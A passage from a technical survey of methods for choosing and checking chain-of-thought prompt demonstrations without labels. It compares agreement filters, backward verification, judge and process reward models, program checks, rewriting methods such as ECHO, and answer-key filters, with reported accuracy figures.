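| 5 short-answer tasks, % exact match | 52.4 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| 2 summary tasks, ROUGE-1 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, % correct | 49.5 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 60.4 |

(The model was PaLM-540B, except on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was PaLM 2-M.)

Random demonstrations gave about three quarters of USP's gain on classification and short-answer tasks, and about half on BIG-Bench Hard. So choosing confident answers helps, but much of the benefit comes from showing the model plausible examples of the task. The summary tasks look different, but that result comes from two datasets, and nearly all of the gain is on WikiLingua, where ROUGE-1 rose from 20.1 to 30.5.

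USP helped most on tasks where the model was unsure without demonstrations, so the model's uncertainty gives a user without labels some idea of when to use USP. It lowered accuracy on a few tasks, including LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Accuracy there fell from 78.7% to 75.0%.

### How often agreed answers are wrong

Wan and colleagues checked COSP's assumption by comparing entropy with correctness. Questions that the model answered correctly had lower entropy, and the link was statistically significant for every pairing of model and dataset except GPT-3 on StrategyQA, where the correlation was 0.04. GPT-3 scored 47.8% there, about what guessing would give, and agreement can hardly identify correct answers when a model does no better than guess. In one StrategyQA demonstration that COSP chose, the question is whether Christina Aguilera was born in the forgotten borough,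 and the rationale is a numbered list of the words in the question.

Several more recent studies measure how many wrong answers would get through the filter, which a correlation doesn't show. On grade-school arithmetic, the share is small. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) took five answers to each GSM8K question from several models, adding noise to the models' internal states to vary the answers. When all five matched, the answer was right about 91 to 97% of the time. For one model, accuracy fell from 91% for unanimous answers to 78% when four agreed and 62% when three did. If 5% of unanimous answers are wrong, a prompt with five of them has about a 77% chance of containing no wrong demonstrations.

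Agreement is less reliable on harder questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two strong models on finance questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. The table compares the error rate on all questions with the rate on those that pass an agreement filter.

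| Questions | Model | Agreement required | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Score of 0.8 | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% of samples | 37% | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% of samples | 42% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 | 80% of samples | 52% | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% of samples | 63% | 48% |
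| GPQA Diamond | Llama-3-8B | 75% of samples | 69% | 71% |

The filter lowers the error rate for every model except Llama-3-8B, which, like GPT-3 on StrategyQA, did about as well as guessing. The size of the drop varies a lot, and with GPT-4.1 it is only 4 points, because the model's samples agreed on 77% of the questions whether the answer was right or not. A prompt with five of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would contain 2.4 wrong ones on average.

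Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The Claude results on GPQA come from 48 questions with ten samples each. Eighteen people in a graduate course ran the GPT-4.1 samples with their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, although Ding later saw the same overconfidence in a smaller run with a recorded version. The GPQA answer key may also be wrong for a few questions. The finance study measured agreement across reworded, translated or reordered versions of each question, which should be a stricter test than sampling one version repeatedly.

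On medical questions, the error rate among unanimous answers varies widely by dataset. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight answers all agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA and 22.3% on MedMCQA, both sets of exam questions. On MedXpertQA, which was written to challenge experts, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The filter would do about as badly there as it did for GPT-3 on GSM8K.

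### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Requiring more agreement does little to remove the remaining errors. In the finance study, 60% of all wrong answers had an agreement score of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so even a threshold of perfect agreement would not remove them.

More samples don't help either if the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used GPT-4.1's answers to estimate which wrong answers it tended to give on each question, then simulated independent samples with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA, and 59 to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. So on multiple-choice questions, much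 of the agreement on wrong answers comes from the model's tendency to pick one particular wrong option.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to reduce the errors that samples agree on. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the cases in which 15 samples and the model's default answer were all wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as size increased, while these repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes would pass an agreement filter.

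Training models to reason at length seems to have the same effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7, so a filter would have fewer wrong answers to catch.

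In 2023, Wan and colleagues suggested a possible remedy: checking whether the rationales agree as well as the answers. *Unanimously Wrong* has since tested a similar idea on unanimous medical answers, scoring how much the rationales varied in meaning. The score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time on MedQA and 61% on another set, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested.

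Shuffling the options between samples is an easy precaution on multiple-choice tasks, because part of the agreement comes only from a preference for certain letters. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same in content on just 35% of 48 questions, and accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

A second model can catch some repeated errors, but how many depends on the task. Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions with free-text answers, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. On the finance questions, which were mostly multiple choice, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 high-agreement errors, about three and a half times as many as expected if their mistakes were independent.

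## Checking the reasoning and rewriting it

COSP asks a model the same question several times, so it misses a misreading that recurs every time. Other checks give the model a different task, such as solving the problem backwards, judging a finished solution, writing a program or answering a reworded question. A mistake then reaches the prompt only if it goes undetected in both tasks.

Researchers have mostly tested these checks for other purposes, such as choosing among several answers to a test question or cleaning training data. Building a prompt is easier in one respect, because rejecting many correct solutions does little harm when there are 600 questions and only eight demonstrations to choose. The important measure is how many of the accepted solutions are wrong.

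### Solving backwards from the answer

Jackie has 10 apples and Adam has 8. How many more apples does Jackie have? Suppose a model has produced two answers, 18 and 2. To test 18, we hide Jackie's 10 and tell the model that Adam has 8 apples and Jackie has 18 more than Adam. It should work out that Jackie has 26, which doesn't match the hidden number. If we test 2 instead, it should get 10, which does match.

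This is *self-verification*, which Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*:

1. Sample five solutions to the question.
2. Have the model turn the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam".
3. Replace one number in the question with X, add the statement, and ask the model for X. Do this ten times for every number in the question.
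4. Choose the answer for which X most often matches the original number.

The method hides each number in turn because some numbers don't affect the answer and so can't be recovered from it. For example, if the question is how much Dana earned at the weekend, no answer will help the model recover the hours she worked on Friday. For questions without suitable numbers, a cruder version asks the model whether all the statements, including the answer, are correct.

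With code-davinci-002 and handwritten demonstrations, self-verification raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. When voting had already narrowed the choice to the two most common answers, self-verification added only 0.3 points. Weng and colleagues found that when the five samples included both right and wrong answers, the method picked a right one 89.0% of the time on MultiArith but only 58.9% on GSM8K, where a random pick would have been right 35.7% of the time.

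Self-verification did less well in a later comparison by Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, which tested text-davinci-003 on six arithmetic datasets. It averaged 75.8%, slightly below a single ordinary solution (76.6%) and well below voting (81.4%). They argue that the rewriting in step 2 can introduce mistakes. Their method, FOBAR, hides the number but otherwise leaves the question unchanged, then adds a fixed sentence that gives the answer and asks for x.

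In their example, the model had to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. It answered 23, the middle number, in 24 of 40 samples and gave the correct answer, 21, in the other 16. The researchers then hid the 69. The model recovered it in all ten attempts when given 21 as the answer, but got 75 every time when given 23.

FOBAR scores each answer as

√(share of the votes × share of the backward matches)

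so 21 scores √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63 and 23 scores almost nothing. A vote alone would have chosen 23. Over the six datasets, FOBAR averaged 83.5% with text-davinci-003, about 2 points more than voting. With GPT-4 the lead was 0.3 points.

Wrong answers can pass, though. Jiang and colleagues found that the model recovered the hidden number only about twice as often with a correct answer as with a wrong one, so a single match is weak evidence. The potato problem, where the model answered 135 minutes instead of 63, shows one way a wrong answer could pass. Suppose we hide the total of 15 potatoes. If the model reads "the rest" correctly, it will divide 135 by the 9 minutes each potato takes, conclude that 15 remain, and add the 8 already cooked to get 23, which doesn't match the hidden total. But if it again counts the time for all the potatoes, it will get 15 and the wrong answer will pass.

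The check also doesn't cover the steps. The solution about 36 penguins would pass because its answer, 12, is correct, even though the model never did the subtraction.

The method helps less outside arithmetic and can be harder to apply. With code-davinci-002, Weng and colleagues reported an average gain of 2.8 points on arithmetic and 0.8 on two other tasks. Jiang and colleagues hid words instead of numbers in the last-letter task, but left CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA for later because it is harder to tell which words to hide.

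### Asking a model to judge the solution

A simpler check is to show a model the question and the solution and ask whether the solution is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

Suppose a judge had the same error rates on text-davinci-002's zero-shot solutions to GSM8K, of which 59.3% were wrong. Out of every 100 solutions, it would accept about 20 wrong ones and 34 correct ones, so 37% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. A prompt with eight accepted solutions would have about three wrong demonstrations on average, compared with 4.7 without the judge.

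*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a suitable measure, *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the GSM8K example, it would be 63% - 41%, or 22 points. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

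The researchers suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from judging their own solutions because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Having the model judge its own demonstrations is probably the least useful way to check them, although it is the obvious choice because Auto-CoT uses one model throughout. Adding more judges also has limited value. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

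### Judging each step

A *process reward model* is a verifier trained to score every step of a solution. The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which the verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026), so a verifier that approves everything scores 0.

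Success on ProcessBench doesn't carry over to harder problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts grade 1,860 steps from solutions to recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open process reward model on ProcessBench, scored 78.3 there and 37.3 on the new set. General models that could reason at length did better:

| Verifier | Accuracy on single steps, % | Score for finding the first error |
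|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.8 | 16.0 |

(The step accuracy gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.)

The weaker verifiers approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. When building a prompt, accepting an incorrect step is worse than rejecting a correct one. Grade-school word problems are much easier to check than olympiad proofs, so the ProcessBench score is probably a better guide for the datasets Auto-CoT used.

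Process reward models also need someone to label reasoning steps, although the labels can come from other questions. One mathematics corpus took about 800,000 human labels, according to *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026). Alternatives to human labeling have had mixed results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and the best result came from a model trained on step labels at large scale. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a verifier trained without labels by transferring a language model's existing ability to judge solutions, so the verifier presumably misses some of the same errors as that model.

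Almost all open verifiers are for mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, found only two trained exclusively on non-mathematical reasoning. Someone with a task like StrategyQA would have to use a general model as the judge.

Judging steps can catch errors that checking against an answer key would miss, such as the penguins' missing subtraction or the woodworker who petrifies the wood. But Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models measure whether a step could still lead to the correct answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. The GSM8K demonstration that gave Mia's age as 16 and corrected it two sentences later might therefore score well.

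### Running the calculation as code

A model can also write a program that solves the problem and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Weng and colleagues tested one such method, PAL (program-aided language models), with code-davinci-002. Its accuracy averaged 83.2% on six arithmetic datasets, compared with 75.3% for written rationales. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 72.0%.

We could check a demonstration by having the model write a program from the question alone and accepting the rationale only if the program's output matches the rationale's answer. This would catch arithmetic slips such as the claim that (79 - 44)/5 is 15. It could also catch errors that recomputing the rationale's equations would miss, because the program is a second attempt at the whole problem. For example, the solution about Laurel's baby outfits contains only correct sums but leaves out the first 24 outfits,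 which a new program might include.

The program can also repeat the mistake. If it puts the old and new baseball cards on separate pages, as the model did, it will round 42/5 up to 9 and 3/5 up to 1, and output the same wrong answer, 10. PAL reports how well programs solve problems, but not how often a program and a rationale agree on a wrong answer. And most questions about everyday facts don't involve any calculation.

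### Solving a reworded question

On-policy self-training includes a check that needs only the model itself. Sick and colleagues use it to filter training data, not prompts. Starting from a topic such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes questions with rationales and answers, and later trains on the ones that pass. The check has two parts:

1. The model solves the question again in a fresh context, without seeing its earlier rationale or answer.
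2. The model rewords the question without changing its meaning, then solves the new version.

A question passes only if both new answers match the original one.

Sick and colleagues tested the check with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 37.5% before training, 42.7% after training on unfiltered data, and 45.4% with the check. The check may have removed more wrong answers than the 2.7-point gain suggests, because wrong answers do little harm with this training method. With the filters off, replacing three quarters of the answers with wrong ones lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 40.8%.

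The full method also discards questions the model always gets right, since it has little to learn from them. Someone choosing demonstrations should keep these questions, because they are among the safest candidates.

Rewording is most useful when the question may be flawed, so it would suit Self-ICL's invented questions, which nothing else checks. Auto-CoT takes its questions from a dataset, where ambiguous wording should be less common, so rewording them is similar to taking two more samples.

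Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still get through, as many did in the finance study, which also reworded its questions.

### ECHO: rewriting each demonstration with the help of the others

Instead of rejecting bad rationales, one can try to improve them. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, start from Auto-CoT's demonstrations and have the model rewrite them. Their method, ECHO, works as follows:

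1. Build one demonstration per cluster as Auto-CoT does, with the same limits on length.
2. Pick a demonstration at random and remove its rationale and answer.
3. Put the other demonstrations in the prompt, in random order, and have the model solve the question again.
4. Replace the old solution with the new one, whatever its answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every demonstration has had a turn. This is one round.
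6. After the chosen number of rounds, keep as many demonstrations as the final prompt needs.

The larger version of ECHO rewrites about 20 demonstrations, as many as fit in the prompt, and keeps the usual four to eight.

Jin and Lu tested it with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the ten datasets from the Auto-CoT paper:

| Method | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Symbolic | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | 80.8 | 65.7 | 87.8 | 79.2 |
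| Handwritten demonstrations | 82.1 | 69.7 | 88.5 | 80.9 |
| ECHO, one round | 81.5 | 68.6 | 91.5 | 80.9 |
| ECHO, about 20 demonstrations, one round | 82.1 | 65.9 | 90.6 | 80.8 |
| ECHO, about 20 demonstrations, four rounds | 83.1 | 70.5 | 90.3 | 82.0 |

(The symbolic tasks are last letters and coin flip.)

The paper's headline gain of 2.8 points over Auto-CoT comes from the last row. Jin and Lu chose four rounds by comparing the accuracy of several settings. That comparison requires an answer key, so the 1.7-point gain from a single round is a fairer estimate for someone who has no answers. With Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, the four-round version scored 74.0%, compared with 71.7% for Auto-CoT and 74.8% for handwritten demonstrations.

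### Does rewriting make the demonstrations more correct?

Jin and Lu offer an argument that it should. Let p(Q, R) be the probability that a set of rationales R is correct for the questions Q. Auto-CoT usually beats zero-shot chain of thought, so rationales written with demonstrations (R₀) should be at least as good as those written without any (R). If the same holds each time the model rewrites them, then

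p(Q, R_T) ≥ … ≥ p(Q, R₁) ≥ p(Q, R₀) ≥ p(Q, R)

where T is the number of rounds.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and only the last inequality has much evidence. Going from no demonstrations to some is a large change, whereas later rounds replace one set of demonstrations with another. Accuracy on the test questions also peaked at four rounds and then declined, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

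In one demonstration, rewriting corrected the answer and later made it wrong again. Danny found 22 bottle caps and 30 wrappers at the park, and now has 17 bottle caps and 57 wrappers. The problem is to find how many wrappers he had at first. The model initially added 30 to 57 and answered 87. After one round of rewriting, it subtracted and got 27, which is correct. After 32 rounds, it included the bottle caps in the calculation and answered 44.

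Even the version with the correct answer had a faulty rationale. After one round, the model also calculated that Danny had started with -5 bottle caps, wrote that this made no sense, and assumed that he had started with none.

Some of the prompts that Jin and Lu publish still contain wrong answers. In one GSM8K demonstration, Cindy has four pets, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. The total is 28, but the rationale ends with "3x + 10 pets". In a SingleEq demonstration, 375 students went on a trip, 4 of them by car, and the rest filled 7 buses. The model divided 375 by 7, got 53.57, and rounded it to 54 students per bus. Subtracting the 4 first gives exactly 53.

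ECHO has no step that would catch these, because it never compares the new answer with the old one. It could also spread an error. If most of the demonstrations contain the same misreading of "the rest", the prompt will include that misreading every time the model rewrites one of them, and the model may copy it into the few that were right. Jin and Lu don't test this directly or count the wrong demonstrations before and after rewriting.

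The ECHO researchers attribute the gains to consistent style, which they think is easier for a model to follow. Their AQuA results fit this explanation. ECHO's best setting scored 59.1%, against 56.7% for handwritten demonstrations, even though two of ECHO's four demonstrations were wrong and all the handwritten ones were right. The lead is only about six questions out of 254. Accuracy also fell when the researchers built a single prompt for a mixture of GSM8K and StrategyQA questions, from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA. No single style suits both kinds of question, but each kind also had fewer demonstrations of its own, which could also have lowered accuracy.

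Rewriting also can't supply a method that none of the demonstrations uses. The handwritten examples for the coin task use a shortcut, counting the flips and checking whether the number is even, while the generated ones follow the coin through each flip. Mixtral-8x7B wasn't good at following the coin, and scored 71.4% with Auto-CoT and 73.8% with ECHO, compared with 97.0% with the handwritten examples.

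### Repairs tested on NoRa

NoRa's demonstrations have correct answers but flawed steps, so they are a good test of whether a model can recover from bad rationales. Zhou and colleagues tried several repair methods with GPT-3.5. The table shows the results for base-9 addition with clean demonstrations and with a low, medium or high number of inaccurate steps.

| Repair | Clean | Low | Medium | High |
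|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Model corrects its own answer | 24.3 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Same, but stops once the answer is correct | 53.6 | 34.7 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| One clean demonstration added | 44.9 | 37.2 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Contrastive denoising | 60.7 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 48.4 |

**Self-correction** here means that the model reviews its answer to the test question without any outside feedback. Even with clean demonstrations, this lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3%, apparently because the model changed many correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was correct, accuracy rose to 53.6% (third row). Self-correction helped slightly when the demonstrations were very bad, but in that case the model had few correct answers to change.

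Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model repair the demonstrations. One method hides parts of the prompt and asks the model to fill them in. It raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 56.3% on the family-relations task with inaccurate steps, but lowered it from 26.0% to 10.5% on the shorter command task. In one base-9 rationale, it left an irrelevant sum in place and introduced a false claim that 14 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9. The rationale still ended with the correct answer, 154, so comparing answers wouldn't have revealed the errors.

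**Contrastive denoising** gives the model one clean demonstration to compare with the noisy ones:

1. Show the model the clean demonstration next to a noisy one, and ask it to rewrite the noisy explanation to match. Do this five times for each noisy demonstration.
2. Discard rewrites whose answer differs from the answer given in the noisy demonstration.
3. Choose two of the remaining rewrites of each demonstration at random and build two prompts from them, adding the clean demonstration to both.
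4. Sample five solutions to the test question across the two prompts, and take the most common answer.

Across all the noisy settings, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.8 points. Part of the gain comes from the clean demonstration itself and part from the rewriting. On base-9 addition with inaccurate steps, average accuracy was 13.1% without a repair, 33.2% with only the clean demonstration added to the prompt, and 53.7% with the full method. At the medium noise level, accuracy was still 49.7% when the researchers used the clean demonstration for the rewriting but left it out of the final prompts.

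Stronger models gained the most. With a medium level of inaccurate steps, Gemini-Pro's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 21.2% to 76.7%. Mixtral-8x7B gained 1 point on that task and 6 to 9 points on two others, and Llama2-70B gained almost nothing on any of the three tasks.

A serious problem with using this method on Auto-CoT's demonstrations is that step 2 assumes the given answer is correct. That is guaranteed in NoRa but not in Auto-CoT. If the model fixed the demonstration about Laurel's baby outfits and reached the correct answer, 87, step 2 would discard the corrected version and keep any rewrite that still reached the original wrong answer, 63.

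### Cost, information and errors caught

The calls in this table are on top of those needed to write the demonstrations and answer each test question once.

| Method | Extra model calls | Information needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 1 per answer, plus 10 for each number in the question | Handwritten examples of backward solving | Answers that don't fit the question's numbers | Faulty steps; misreadings repeated in reverse |
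| Judge model | 1 per solution | Ideally, a model from another family | Visible mistakes in the answer or the steps | Many, since judges often accept wrong solutions |
| Process reward model | 1 scoring pass per solution | Usually human step labels from other problems | Wrong steps in mathematics | Most errors in very hard problems |
| Program | 1 per solution | A way to run code | Arithmetic slips; some missing steps | Misreadings repeated in the program |
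| Fresh and reworded questions | 3 per solution | None | Unstable answers; ambiguous questions | Consistent errors |
| ECHO | 1 per demonstration per round | None, but choosing the number of rounds takes answers | Some errors, by chance or by example | Errors the demonstrations share |
| Self-correction | At least 1 per test question | None | Some wrong answers to test questions | Its own harmful changes |
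| Contrastive denoising | 5 per demonstration and 4 per test question | One clean demonstration, and correct answers for the others | Irrelevant or inaccurate steps | Wrong answers |

Most of these methods add few model calls because they run only once per dataset. Suppose we check 16 candidates to find eight demonstrations for GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. Checking them with a program and a judge from another model family would take 32 calls in total, and solving fresh and reworded versions would take 48. Self-verification would take 496 if each question contained three numbers. ECHO's larger version, with four rounds, adds about 76 calls, or 5.8% of the number of test questions.

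Contrastive denoising takes much more compute because it samples five solutions to every test question. On GSM8K that would require 6,595 calls instead of 1,319, not counting the rewrites.

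## What a small number of known answers buys

All the checks so far try to work without correct answers. But Auto-CoT puts the same eight or so demonstrations in front of every question, so a person only has to check solutions until they find eight good ones, without supplying answers for the rest of the dataset.

### Ten checks for eight demonstrations

A person can check the model's solutions one at a time by working out each answer, and keep the solutions that are right. If the model's error rate is e, finding k correct demonstrations takes k / (1 - e) checks on average.

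Zhang and colleagues measured a zero-shot error rate of 21.3% on MultiArith, so getting eight correct demonstrations would take 8 / 0.787, or about 10 checks on average. Ten checks are enough 64% of the time, and twelve are enough 91% of the time. In the frequent-error cluster, where 52.3% of solutions were wrong, finding one correct demonstration takes 1 / 0.477, or about 2 checks on average. Keeping Auto-CoT's rule of one question per cluster therefore adds little work. The average total is 10.5 checks if the clusters are equal in size and the other seven have error rates similar to one another.

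A harder dataset or a weaker model requires more checks. GSM8K would take about 20 with the same model, because 59.3% of the model's solutions were wrong. Applying Auto-CoT's acceptance rules first would cut this to about 10. PaLM-62B got only 8.6% of GSM8K right, so it would need 93 checks, and correcting the wrong solutions would be quicker than continuing to look for right ones.

A person can also read the steps while checking the answer, which would catch faulty ones like those in the problem about 36 penguins.

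This works less well when only an expert can check the answers. Checking ten word problems takes a few minutes, but checking ten of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond might require a physicist, a chemist and a biologist. Wan and colleagues add that it may be impossible to write even a few examples in advance for a task nobody has seen before.

The number of answers to check also grows with the number of tasks. Finding eight correct demonstrations for each of the 23 tasks in the Self-ICL experiments would take about 350 checks in total, given the model's zero-shot accuracy of 53.2%. That is still feasible, but a service whose users keep bringing new tasks would have to keep checking answers indefinitely.

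The last case is a method that chooses new demonstrations for every query. If it retrieves the most similar questions, any solution in the collection could appear in a prompt, so someone would have to check all 600 solutions on MultiArith. For Self-ICL, which invents new questions for each query, the number would be 16,533.

### Using an answer key as a filter

If a dataset already has answers, a program can check generated rationales with an *answer-based filter*, which keeps a rationale only if its answer matches the ground-truth answer.

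Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such a filter to train a model in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it solve every question in the CommonsenseQA training set. They kept the rationales with correct answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they also supplied the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

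STaR raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 68.8% with its filter alone and 72.5% with the filter and hints. Training on the answers without rationales gave 60.0%. STaR requires far more than a few labels, since it used all 9,741 training questions, but its filter has the same weaknesses as a filter for prompt demonstrations.

The main weakness is that a demonstration can pass the filter by luck. With five options, a random guess passes 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more solutions at a higher temperature to get more training data produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Resampling a demonstration until its answer matches could cause the same problem. On a yes/no question, a model that guesses has an 87.5% chance of matching within three attempts.

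The key can also be wrong, or at least debatable. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the task is to choose where he might have been. The options include an airport, but the keyed answer is a train station. Filtering by the key would discard a sensible rationale for the airport. Even the handwritten CommonsenseQA demonstrations by Wei and colleagues contained an incorrect answer, which Zelikman and colleagues fixed before using them.

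### Choosing among correct demonstrations

Automate-CoT uses the answer key twice, first to filter the rationales and then to choose the best combination of them. Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, describe the method roughly as follows:

1. Have the model write one rationale for each labeled question, and keep those with correct answers until the pool contains 100.
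2. For each position in the prompt, give every candidate in the pool a probability of filling it.
3. Draw several prompts using these probabilities, and measure how much probability the model assigns to the correct answers on 100 training questions.
4. Make the candidates from the better prompts more likely and those from the worse prompts less likely. Repeat this for five passes through the training questions.
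5. Choose the combination with the highest accuracy on another 100 labeled questions.

The second use of the key matters because correct demonstrations don't always make a good prompt. When the researchers drew demonstrations from the pool at random, accuracy varied a lot and was often lower than with handwritten ones. Order mattered a little too. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 68.4% with the chosen demonstrations in their selected order, and between 66.6% and 67.8% with the same demonstrations in five random orders.

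With text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT averaged 70.6% on eleven tasks, compared with 68.0% for handwritten demonstrations. The method did no better than the handwritten prompt when its pool held only 10 candidates, but it did better with 20 or more.

The main version of Shum and colleagues' method starts from handwritten examples, so it is fairer to compare Auto-CoT with the version that writes its rationales using zero-shot chain of thought. That version scored 49.1% on GSM8K and 59.3% on last letters, where Auto-CoT scored 47.9% and 59.7%. It led by 4.8 points on SVAMP, but the lead is hard to interpret because Shum and colleagues report two different scores for handwritten demonstrations on that dataset (68.9% and 73.5%). This is a modest improvement for a method that uses at least 200 known answers.

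### Filling a long prompt

Reinforced ICL, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), uses the filter to produce many more demonstrations. It samples several rationales for each labeled question, keeps those that reach the correct answer, and can put a hundred or more in one prompt.

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, used GPT-4.1 to test a variant that needs only one attempt per question. They showed the model each question with its correct answer and asked for an explanation. This guarantees a correct answer but not a correct explanation. For example, a model given 12 as the answer to the penguin problem can stop as soon as it reaches a 12, even if its reasoning is wrong.

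On eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, accuracy averaged 87.1% with 8 demonstrations and 91.0% with 100 or 150. But the researchers chose these tasks because more demonstrations helped in a trial run, so the average gain on other tasks would probably be smaller. On MATH500, GSM8K and GPQA, longer prompts didn't help GPT-4.1.

A small part of a long prompt may provide much of its benefit. Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 condense all the demonstrations into a short "cheat sheet", which scored 90.0% with about 2,000 input tokens instead of 42,000. *From Few to Many* (2025) likewise found that a few examples often accounted for much of a long prompt's performance.

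A cheat sheet is also short enough for a person to check. In a task about what a pronoun refers to, the model often relied on common sense when the right answer was "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues found the part of the cheat sheet that encouraged this, removed it, and told the model not to use world knowledge. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

### Auto-CoT with an answer check

The smallest change to Auto-CoT would be to add an answer check. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Chinese Metaphor Recognition Using a Multi-stage Prompting Large Language Model*, did nearly this for a competition. One of the competition's tasks was to choose the parts of a metaphor, such as the thing described and the thing it is compared to, from four options.

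The questions were sorted into three clusters, and the language model Qwen2-plus wrote a rationale for each question. Each cluster supplied one demonstration, a short question whose generated answer matched the key. The final prompt also listed the four options with confidence scores from a smaller model trained on the task.

On a validation set of 500 questions, the full method scored 98.0% with the demonstrations and 97.4% without them, a difference of three questions. The paper's text gives the higher score as 97.8%, which would make the difference two questions. The demonstrations had little room to help because the smaller model scored 97.0% by itself. Without that model's confidence scores, the prompt with demonstrations scored 90.6%, while Qwen2-plus alone scored 73.0%. Some of that gap may come from the instruction to think step by step. The study didn't test demonstrations without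 the answer check, so its results don't show how much the check contributed.

### Labeling the questions that confuse the model

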